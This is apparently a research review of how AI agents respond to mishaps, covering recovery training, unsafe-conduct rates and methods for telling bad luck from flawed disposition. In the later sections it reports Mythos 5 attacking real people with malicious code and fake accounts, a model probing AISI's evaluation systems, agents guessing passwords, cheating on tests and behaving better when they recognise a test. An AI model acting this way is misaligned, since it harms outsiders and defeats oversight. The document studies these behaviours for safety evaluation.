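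### How often this happens

The incidents don't show how likely a stuck agent on an open network is to do harm. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of roughly 141,000 transcripts searched, or about one in 23,500, but that search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident of similar severity, which makes seven runs in all, or one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts had little to do with stuck agents on open networks, so neither figure measures that risk.

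A useful estimate of how often runs would include unsafe conduct after getting stuck is the chance that a run gets stuck multiplied by the chance of unsafe conduct once it is stuck. Chen and colleagues estimate the second number at 3.8% on average for coding agents without a handover tool. If 1% of runs hit a barrier that only outside help can remove, about one run in 2,600 would contain an unsafe request. If 10% did, it would be about one in 260. For Gemini 3.5 Flash alone, it would be about one in 550 and one in 55. The experiment can't measure how often runs get stuck in practice, because the researchers decided how often to break the environment. Deployed agents may also have safeguards that these agents lacked, or face temptations that these tasks did not include.

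The share of unsafe conduct that mishaps account for also varies widely between settings. In the blocked coding tasks, mishaps accounted for essentially all of it, since the runs without a fault contained no unsafe requests. In the workflows that Ma and colleagues tested, targeted faults raised the rate of unprotected action from 33.5% to 49.4%, so about two-thirds of the unprotected action in the runs with faults would probably have happened anyway.

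## Whether agents can be trained or equipped to recover

The demonstrations used to train agents mostly show tasks going well. An agent that learns only from them has seen few mistakes such as a wrong folder or a half-finished payment, so it has had little chance to learn how to recover from them. The optimistic view is that recovery is an ordinary skill missing from this data, and that developers can teach it.

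The worry about training agents to recover is that developers usually judge recovery by whether the agent finished the task. Rewarding an agent for finishing after trouble encourages repair, but it can also encourage forcing a way past a barrier, hiding damage or producing whatever the grader will accept. An agent might get better at fixing mistakes and worse at knowing when to stop, so both views could be right.

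### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the origin of most current methods. Ross and colleagues designed it for programs that learn by copying an expert:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains to copy the expert's choices.
2. The learner does the task itself, mistakes included, and the system records every state it reaches.
3. The expert says what to do in each of those states.
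4. The new answers join all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designers keep the version that does best in validation.

One test of DAgger was a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. More laps by the human expert did not help a learner that only copied them, because the laps were nearly identical and taught it little about getting back from the edge. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., learners that only copied the expert often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and never showed how to jump from right beside it.

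For plain copying, the extra cost of mistakes can grow with the square of a run's length. Ross and colleagues show that DAgger can bring the bound down to about

*u* × *T* × ε

where *T* is the number of steps, ε is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose ε is 1%, a run has 100 steps, and the expert can make up for any slip at a cost of three. The bound is then 3, compared with 100 for plain copying at the same error rate. If a wrong action can't be undone, however, *u* can be as large as the rest of the run, and the advantage disappears. Learning what an expert would do after deleting the only backup is not much use.

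### DAgger for language-model agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents that fix software bugs. The learners were small Qwen3 models, and a larger coding model served as the expert. A weak learner acting alone soon reaches hopeless states, where the expert's advice helps little. So at each turn, a weighted random draw decides whether to use the learner's action or the expert's, and the expert's share shrinks as training continues. The learner always trains on what the expert would have done, whichever model acts.

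These are the success rates on the bugs in SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the expert's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the learner takes every action itself and trains to match the expert's probabilities for each token. The reinforcement learning result is not a fair comparison because that model trained on only 293 tasks, while the others trained on 2,338.

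The researchers also measured how far the learner's choices diverged from the expert's in states the learner had reached. With copying, the gap narrowed at first, then widened later in training. With DAgger, it stayed small, as expected from the theory. But the researchers reported success and kinds of failure, not recovery from mistakes, so the gains could come from fewer mistakes, better recovery or both.

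*PivotOPD* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It tests agents on 72 pivotal mistakes, with eight continuations from each. The original model finished the task in 8.3% of these continuations, and standard distillation raised that to 20.3%. A version trained only to prevent such mistakes reached 45.8%, and one also trained to recover from them reached 72.7%. Recovery training clearly helped, but more than half of the improvement over the original model came without it, perhaps because knowing how to avoid a mistake also helps an agent fix it.

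### Whose mistakes the data contains

An expert can't label every state by hand in a desktop environment, so Bu and colleagues generated recovery data automatically. Their method, RoTS, builds a tree of runs for each of 20,000 tasks. On branches that succeeded, it looks for fragile states, where a critic model judges that many of the agent's possible next actions would be wrong. The agent continues from those states, which produces new mistakes. On branches that failed, another model compares the run with neighbouring runs, locates the error and writes advice. A recovery agent then uses that advice to continue from the error.

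Bu and colleagues trained their models only on the steps that critics judged correct, but left earlier mistakes in the context. This way, a model can learn to respond to a mistake without learning to make it. With similar sampling budgets and equal amounts of training data, a model trained on ordinary repeated attempts succeeded after an error 12.1% of the time. Adding the search for fragile states raised this rate to 14.4%, adding recoveries instead raised it to 18.1%, and adding both raised it to 22.1%.

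Another of their comparisons is better evidence that agents can be trained to recover. Training on 100,000 steps from human demonstrations gave 10.4% success after an error. Replacing a tenth of those steps with examples of people correcting their own mistakes raised success to 11.5%, while replacing the same share with examples of agents correcting agents' mistakes raised it to 19.5%. People and agents make different kinds of mistakes, and the agent seems to need practice on the kinds it will make.

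Training an agent on too many examples of reflection hurts its performance. When steps that reflect on a mistake made up 10% of the training data, the agent completed 21.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. When they made up 30%, it completed 14.8%, fewer than with no such steps. Even the final models sometimes wasted steps reconsidering earlier decisions.

*ReTerm* (2026) describes a similar method for terminal work. It restores the files and history from a smaller model's failed attempts, has a stronger model continue from there, and keeps about 10,000 good recoveries for training. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), Hu and colleagues, who built the long desktop workflows discussed earlier, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 verified recoveries. With a clean start, the share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on successful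 runs of the same workflows helped much less, so familiarity with the tasks can't explain most of the gain. The model also got better at recovering from other agents' errors, mainly when it took over early, but complete recovery from later points remained difficult.

### Reinforcement learning from broken states

In reinforcement learning, an agent trains on its own attempts, so its training includes its own mistakes without anyone having to collect them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether this is enough to teach recovery. It tests a model on the same 191 histories, each containing a failed tool call, before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model corrected the call in its next action 27.2% of the time before that training and 41.4% after.

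Training usually rewards an agent with a single score at the end of a run, which gives little information about which response to an error helped. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) addresses this by turning each failed tool call into a new starting point. A second model writes feedback on the error, and the agent then tries several ways of continuing. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy on multi-turn tool use from 42.75% to 46.75%.

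An agent that corrects one call often still fails the task. In the 727 runs with errors that *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time if they recovered from every error, 18.0% if they recovered from only some, and 20.6% if they recovered from none. Harder tasks probably produce more errors and more unrepaired ones, so these figures overstate the effect of recovery alone. Still, they suggest that a training method could considerably raise the share of errors agents recover from while barely changing how many tasks they complete.

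Lim and colleagues tested how the mix of training states affects a small phone agent. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent proposes actions for recorded states without carrying them out. These are the success rates for some of the mixes, each with the same amount of training:

| Training data | From scratch | Just after an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 20.0% | 21.5% |
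| Ordinary phone data | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Only states just after an error | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 40% ordinary, 35% just after an error, 25% just before one | 27.7% | 26.2% |

Training only on broken states gave the best recovery, while the mix in the last row improved both scores. But the percentages are based on only 65 test cases, so the agent trained only on broken states recovered in six more cases and succeeded from scratch in one fewer. Including error states plausibly helps, but the best proportions are unknown.

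### Reward models that can't recognise a repair

The phone agent's proposed actions never took effect, so Lim and colleagues scored them with a reward model, which learns from examples to predict which of two actions is better. They also tested whether such models can recognise a good repair. At each of 100 saved states, they chose two possible next actions and had 12 agents continue from each one. They counted the action that led to more successes as the better one.

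One reward model ranked 90% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 49% of these, about the same as guessing. Its training data consisted of clean runs with errors inserted, which again suggests that artificial mistakes are a poor substitute for an agent's own. Phone agents without any reward training did somewhat better. The best ranked 60% of the pairs correctly, based on which action it was more likely to take.

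In the training described above, Lim and colleagues used the reward model that scored 49%. It may still judge ordinary choices well enough to be useful, since they had picked the test pairs from real recovery attempts for their large differences in outcome. But the training reward rose by similar amounts for every mix of data, including the one with the worst average success. An agent can therefore get better at earning its reward without getting better at recovering.

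People's preferences can also serve as the standard for a good recovery. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have already done harm. In one scenario, an agent has posted a file of employees' details in a public channel. It can delete the message, check who still has access, send the file to the right people and tell them what happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten recovery plans for each scenario, and a small reward model trained on 1,130 human comparisons chose one for the agent to carry out, so the agent itself needed no training. The researchers estimate that people would prefer the resulting repair 67% of the time over the one the agent made unaided.

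That figure measures which repair people prefer, not how much damage remains. People also disagreed about which repairs were better. Agreement between two people judging the same pair of plans was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People tended to favour quick, narrow plans over thorough ones, so a reward model trained on their preferences may rank a slower plan lower even when it would prevent the problem from recurring. The system also needs something else to detect the harm first.

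### Choosing among finished runs

The Scout verifier also leaves the agent unchanged. Rahman and colleagues trained it on runs in which people had marked each step as correct or wrong. A larger model first wrote an explanation for each set of labels, and Scout learned to produce similar analyses. Scout then wrote its own analyses, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that matched the human labels.

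Most steps are correct even in failed runs, which makes the reward hard to design. Suppose a failed run has 30 correct steps and three wrong ones. If the reward were the average accuracy on the two kinds of step, a verifier that called every step correct would score 0.5 without catching any mistakes. For failed runs, Rahman and colleagues instead used

0.7 × (share of correct steps recognised × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

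The verifier that approves everything now scores 0. A verifier that recognises 27 of the 30 correct steps, identifies two of the three wrong ones and gives the right verdict scores 0.72. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any specific mistake.

Scout raised the Terminal-Bench score to 90.2%, as mentioned earlier, by picking from five finished attempts at each of the 89 tasks the one it rated most likely to be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%, or about five fewer tasks.

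Selection avoids a bad path without repairing it. If an agent builds a website in the wrong folder in three of five attempts, Scout can choose one of the other two, but the agent is no more likely to notice the mistake next time. If all five attempts contain the mistake, Scout has no good one to choose. The discarded attempts must also not affect anything outside their own copies of the environment, because five attempts at issuing a refund could pay the customer five times.

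A good choice by this standard may still be unsafe. Rahman and colleagues' annotators counted a step as wrong only if it led away from a solution. Deleting somebody else's data to make room for a build might not count as wrong, so Scout could choose a run that did this.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also flag a mistake during a run, giving the agent a chance to repair it. Their tests of task success cover only finished runs.

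### Rolling back

A harness can save checkpoints during a run and return the agent to one after a mistake. The agent then doesn't have to work out a repair, but something still has to notice the mistake and choose the right checkpoint. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs, while in most of the others the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also listed the controls that would have both observed the problem and reached it in each run. They listed checkpoints in only one run, presumably because a checkpoint doesn't detect problems. They listed an independent judge that reads unused evidence in 74% of runs, and a contract that fixes the task's terms at the start in 67%. These are judgements about recorded runs, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

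Rollback would probably help even less in ordinary office work, where agents can take actions that restoring their memory won't undo, such as sending an email. Almost none of these runs changed a system outside the agents' own workspace.

Rolling back only the agent's record, and not the environment, can lower the agent's accuracy. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* compares ways of giving an agent the correct value after a mistake. Adding it as a truthful note beside the original error raised the agent's accuracy on the remaining steps to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note. Recording it as something the agent had already done lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. That record hid the fact that the environment still needed fixing.

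### What rewarding completion may teach

Suppose finishing a task earns one point and any other ending earns nothing. An agent facing a locked account has a 2% chance of finishing if it guesses passwords and no chance if it stops. Guessing earns more on average, so training will reinforce it if the agent finds this strategy. A reward of 0.3 points for stopping and handing the task over would make that the better choice. But the agent would then also gain by abandoning any task it had less than a 30% chance of finishing, unless the grader could tell which tasks were blocked.

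The choice of training examples can create the same bias without any explicit reward. Lim and colleagues included only errors that an agent could recover from, and Hu and colleagues trained on verified recoveries. An agent that trains only on such examples never sees a case where the right response to an error is to give up. Automatic judges add another risk. The critics that Bu and colleagues used to filter their data agreed with people about 90% of the time, and some of the disagreements could be over steps that only looked right.

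In Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5, adding impossible tasks reduced biased reasoning, which suggests that rewarding an agent for accepting failure can counter these pressures. But it is not known how strongly recovery training creates them. The main results from Li and colleagues on DAgger, from Bu and colleagues and from Lim and colleagues cover task success, responses to errors and kinds of failure, but don't show whether the trained agents became more likely to push past a barrier, hide damage or break a rule. Researchers could test this by giving agents the blocked coding tasks from Chen and colleagues before and after recovery training.

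The closest measurement involves simple programmed agents instead of trained models. In *ToolMisuseBench*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) added a rule for repairing failed tool calls. Recovery from timeouts rose from zero to 50%, but overall success stayed at 25%, partly because no agent succeeded on tasks with authorisation faults or rate limits. They report that the repairing agents broke more policies when a tool's interface had changed, and suggest that over-correction was the cause. Across all tasks, however, the violation rate fell only slightly, from 16.8% to 16.6%.

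Recovery training can also target unsafe conduct. *Self-ReSET* (2026) collects passages in which a model's own reasoning has become unsafe, starts new attempts from those passages, and rewards the model for returning to safe reasoning and a safe answer. This is close to DAgger's central idea but uses a reward instead of an expert. Because the model practises on unsafe reasoning rather than on blocked tasks or damaged environments, it may not learn when to stop acting.

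## How evaluators can tell misfortune from a flawed disposition

Suppose agent A encounters a mishap in 20% of its runs and acts unsafely in 5% of those. Agent B encounters one in only 2% of its runs but acts unsafely in half of them. If neither acts unsafely without a mishap, both act unsafely in 1% of all runs. But in a setting where 20% of each agent's runs include the same kinds of mishap as before, A would still act unsafely in 1% of runs and B in 10%. To predict how an agent will behave in a new setting, an evaluator needs the conditional rate, meaning how often the agent acts unsafely once a mishap has happened.

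Ordinary test runs reveal little about how often an agent acts unsafely after a mishap. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs without acting unsafely, and five of those runs include a mishap. If its chance of acting unsafely after a mishap is *p*, the chance of five safe responses is (1 − *p*)^5. This equals 5% when *p* is about 45%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is about 45%. Counting all 100 runs would give a bound of 3%, but 95 of them had no mishap and so provide no evidence about how the agent responds to one.

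To lower the bound to 5%, evaluators need to observe 59 mishaps with no unsafe response. If 5% of runs contain a mishap, that takes about 1,180 ordinary runs. Evaluators need far fewer runs if they stage mishaps or restore saved ones, but 59 reruns from one saved state only show how the agent acts in that state.

### From one bad run to a cause

An evaluator often starts with a single bad run and has to work out how much of it to blame on the agent. The methods from the earlier experiments combine into a procedure:

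1. Check whether the harness produced the bad outcome or kept the agent from stopping.
2. Look for the first mistake, judging each step on the evidence the agent had at that step.
3. Find out whether any action could have repaired the damage, and whether the agent had a safe way to stop.
4. Restore the state just before the unsafe action and run the same agent from it many times.
5. Run other agents from the same state.
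6. Change the mishap, the agent's information and the permitted ways to end the run, and rerun the agent each time.

The reruns answer three questions that the psychologist Harold Kelley described in 1967 in a theory of how people explain behaviour. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing again in the same state. Consensus is whether other agents do it too. Distinctiveness is whether the agent does it only in that kind of state. Different answers point to different causes:

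| Same agent, same state | Other agents, same state | Same agent, other states | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely does it again | Rarely do it | Rarely does it | Chance within the run |
| Usually does it again | Mostly do it | Rarely does it | The state |
| Usually does it again | Rarely do it | Often does it | The agent |
| Usually does it again | Rarely do it | Rarely does it | This agent in this kind of state |
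| Usually does it again | Mostly do it | Often does it | A disposition that many agents share |

Kelley was writing about people, and other people are often a reasonable standard for judging someone's behaviour. Comparing AI agents with each other can be less reliable, because developers train most agents to finish tasks and many could therefore have the same flaw. If every model guesses passwords when it can't log in, replacing the model won't help, but the guessing is still wrong.

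Rare behavior also matters more when an operator may run the same agent millions of times. If an agent deletes a database in 3% of reruns from a given state, which runs those are is a matter of chance, but the 3% rate is still a fact about the agent in that state. It is a serious one if other agents never delete the database.

An agent's own explanation cannot replace these comparisons. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* ran its patience test on eight models under 64 combinations of circumstances. Letting the models see what others were doing barely changed how often they gave in, but it changed the reasons they stated.

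### Faults in the harness

Evaluators can blame an agent for a failure that started in the software around it. In Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, people named the agent responsible and the decisive step for each run. Wang, Wen and colleagues found the content-filter crashes mentioned earlier in these runs. The filter ended 26 of the 58 runs by the Magentic-One team of agents, and in 25 of those the harness issued the final answer. The people labeling the runs blamed the coordinating agent for four of these 25 failures and other agents, mostly the web-browsing agent, for the other 21.

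Some of those labels may correctly identify an earlier mistake. The browsing agent could have misread a page long before the crash, and eight of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated had both a harness fault and a separate fault. But the labels omit the crash. A tool for finding the cause of failures would score well on these runs by blaming the browsing agent for the model provider's error. This problem is easy to avoid, since a simple text search of the logs found all the crashes.

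### What the agent could have known

Deciding whether an agent made a mistake or was unlucky is hard, even for careful readers. Rahman and colleagues had two people read each run and judge its steps without hindsight. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled the disagreements.

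*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows for bad luck by letting annotators label a step correct, wrong or neutral. A step is neutral, for example, if the agent opens a valid web address and the page is missing. Pairs of experts gave the same label to 89.1% of 8,509 steps. Another rule counts every later step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent fixes the error. This rule is less suitable for assigning blame, because an agent that acts sensibly on one false belief could appear to have made a dozen mistakes.

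People can't read every run, so evaluators often ask a language model to find the mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this. The table gives the best result that any of the six achieved on each measure:

| Kind of task | Average run | Exact first mistake | Within three steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software bugs | 28 steps | 26.8% | 48.7% |
| Terminal tasks | 33 steps | 32.3% | 54.2% |
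| Biological data analysis | 10 steps | 63.2% | 84.2% |

The last row looks much better than it is, because a window of three steps on either side can cover seven of the ten steps in an average run.

The models were better at telling whether a run had gone wrong at all, but they made different mistakes. On software bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failed runs. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of them, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had actually succeeded. An agent's apparent record could therefore depend on which model reviewed it. Fan and colleagues found that models also tend to call steps correct and have trouble telling neutral steps from wrong ones, which makes them especially unreliable for separating bad luck from error.

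The judge can also spoil the reruns by placing the first mistake too late, because the restored state will already contain the damage and every agent will start with it. Restoring from several steps before the one the judge picked reduces this risk, but some reruns will then never reach the mishap.

To judge how the agent responded to the damage, an evaluator also needs to know whether a repair was possible. Dokme and colleagues point out that even when a repair exists, the agent may have lacked the information to find it. Missing a fix that depends on a record the agent had no way to look up should not count against the agent.

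### A real incident, rerun

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used many of these comparisons to investigate unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during one of the institute's hacking tests in July 2026. The model attacked real people who had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick AI coding assistants into helping. The model called these people "personas" in its reasoning, as if they were part of the exercise. If the evidence had supported that belief, the attack might have been an honest mistake.

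Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, concluded that it did not. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the maintainer being simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model.

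The researchers then tested whether the false belief had caused the attack. They summarized the log up to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added facts to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they let the model continue from the summary, while another model simulated the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed.

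Correcting Mythos 5's information changed its answers much more easily than its behavior. After about four additions, it usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every rerun, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

They also put other models in the same position. Six of the seven models tested, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. That so many models behaved this way suggests the position itself was a strong influence, although the other models were continuing from a summary of Mythos 5's work.

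To find out how the models act in other states, the researchers ran eight of them through 100 simulated scenarios. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task, so the model was already in trouble. They measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---:|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
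| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5 attacked consistently across many different scenarios, and far more often than most other models, so the results suggest a disposition. GPT-5.5 is harder to judge. It often attacked when it resumed the real incident, but it never delivered an attack in these scenarios, mainly because of practical obstacles such as being unable to create an account. Its score of zero may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity rather than restraint. The reasons for holding back come from the models' own reasoning, so they are only a rough guide.

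### Dividing up the variance

With several agents, several states and many reruns of each combination, an evaluator can estimate how much each factor contributes. Let *Y* be 1 if a run contains unsafe conduct and 0 if it does not. Then

*Y* = overall rate + agent + state + interaction + residual

The agent term is the difference between that agent's average and the overall rate, and the state term is the difference between that state's average and the overall rate. The interaction term is what must be added to the overall rate and these two terms to get the rate for that agent in that state. The residual is the difference between a single run's outcome and that rate. If every combination of agent and state has the same number of runs, the variances of the four terms add up to the total variance.

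The following rates of unsafe conduct are invented:

| | Locked account | Lost target | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent X | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Agent Y | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Average | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Each agent's average is 15 points from the overall rate of 30%, so the variance due to the agent is 0.15², or 0.0225. Each state's average is 20 points away, which gives 0.04. Without an interaction, agent Y's rate with a lost target would be 30 + 15 + 20 = 65%. It is 80%, so the interaction adds 15 points. The interaction also moves each of the other three rates up or down by 15 points, so its variance is 0.0225. Within each combination of agent and state, the variance between runs is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate, and this averages 0.125.

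| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent | 0.0225 | 10.7% |
| State | 0.0400 | 19.0% |
| Interaction | 0.0225 | 10.7% |
| Residual | 0.1250 | 59.5% |

Y is reckless when it loses its target, but not in general, since the two agents behave equally well with a locked account. The interaction between agent and mishap is therefore part of the evidence about Y's disposition, and averaging across mishaps would hide it.

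Even when the evaluator knows every rate exactly, a yes-or-no outcome varies a lot between runs unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. The large residual therefore doesn't mean that conduct is mostly luck.

The number of reruns matters too. With one run per combination, as in the main SecondChance experiment, evaluators cannot separate the interaction from the residual. Five runs per combination are still too few to measure a rate well. An agent with a true rate of 50% will often act unsafely in just one of five runs, or in four, and these chance differences can look like an interaction.

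Most variance decompositions of real agent runs concern task success. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) covers 432 configurations of agents and tasks, with five runs each. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration. On every task, the amount of information the agent received affected scores more than the choice of model did.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) pools several benchmarks and attributes about 33% of the variance to task difficulty, 26% to differences between benchmarks and 24% to the residual. The interaction between task and model accounts for less than 1%. That share could be much larger for unsafe conduct, because some models in Anthropic's reruns behaved well at one point in a run and badly at another.

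All of these comparisons should use the same harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models did 15 customer-service tasks in four harnesses, and GPT-4o's success rate varied by up to 27 percentage points between harnesses. Some of that was noise, since repeating a single setup could change a score by about 13 points. Still, an evaluator who compares two models in different harnesses could easily mistake a difference in software for a difference in disposition.

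### Agents that stay out of trouble

A good agent should also avoid mishaps, but a conditional rate doesn't measure this, and carelessness can even make the rate look better. In 1,000 runs, agent B has 20 mishaps and acts unsafely after 10 of them, a rate of 50%. If B also made 180 trivial slips, such as mistyping file names, and handled them all safely, it would have 10 unsafe responses to 200 mishaps, a rate of 5%. Agent A has the same figures, so it might be no safer than B in serious trouble.

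Evaluators need to measure how well agents avoid mishaps separately from how they respond to them. They can give all agents the same tasks and count the mishaps each could have avoided, then start all of them from the same set of troubled states and measure what they do. Misfortunes belong only in the second measurement, since no agent could have avoided them. The first measurement also has to include how much work each agent finishes, because an agent shouldn't get full credit for avoiding mishaps by handing over every difficult task.

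### Agents that recognise a test

Another weakness of staged mishaps is that an agent may realise it is in a test. Watching agents in ordinary use would avoid this problem, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

An agent that recognises a test can distort the results in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may take actions it would avoid in the real world, so the test overstates the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger.

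AISI's 100 scenarios show signs of both. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. The later Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked far less, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

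An evaluator can estimate the effect by changing the clues that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what it calls a very tentative experiment, in which peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A good result for Fable 5.2 in an obvious test would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

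Bad conduct in a test is more informative. The agent's belief that nobody was real is a weak excuse, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated in July, when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired conduct as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated. They add that some models express the same belief in ordinary use.

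Restoring a state from a real run makes a test more convincing because the history is genuine, but the tested model can still notice the simulation if another model simulates everything that happens next. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its reruns of the July incident because the model was too aware of the simulation.

### When bad luck is an excuse

Evaluators can excuse a failure as bad luck if the agent acted sensibly on the evidence it had and could not have found a safer option. Suppose an agent sends a payment, the system reports that it failed, and the agent checks the account balance and finds no money missing. If the agent pays again and both payments later go through, it was unlucky. If it paid again without checking the balance, the false error message only partly explains the double payment. The content-filter crashes are a simpler case because no agent wrote the answers that the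 harness issued.

A misfortune can excuse a failed task without excusing what the agent does next. AISI describes a hacking test that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The misconfiguration made failing the test unavoidable, but it did not require the model to attack anything else.

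False information partly excuses an agent's conduct. An agent whose instructions say it has no internet access has some reason to think that a website it reaches is a copy. The strength of the excuse depends on what the agent does with better information. If it stops once it learns that the site is real, the false instruction explains most of its conduct. Mythos 5 kept attacking after 16 additions to its summary, so its belief about the maintainer was probably not the main cause.

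An agent's unsafe behaviour can also be more excusable if it had no good way to stop. In Chen and colleagues' blocked coding tasks, agents made far fewer unsafe requests once they had a tool for handing over to a person. This is a good reason to provide the tool, but it only weakly excuses the earlier requests, because the agents could already end their runs and mark the work as unverified.

An agent can be unsafe to use even if it wasn't to blame for the first incident. If nearly every model does harm when its target disappears, the operator has to either keep targets from disappearing or cut the agent off from outside systems.
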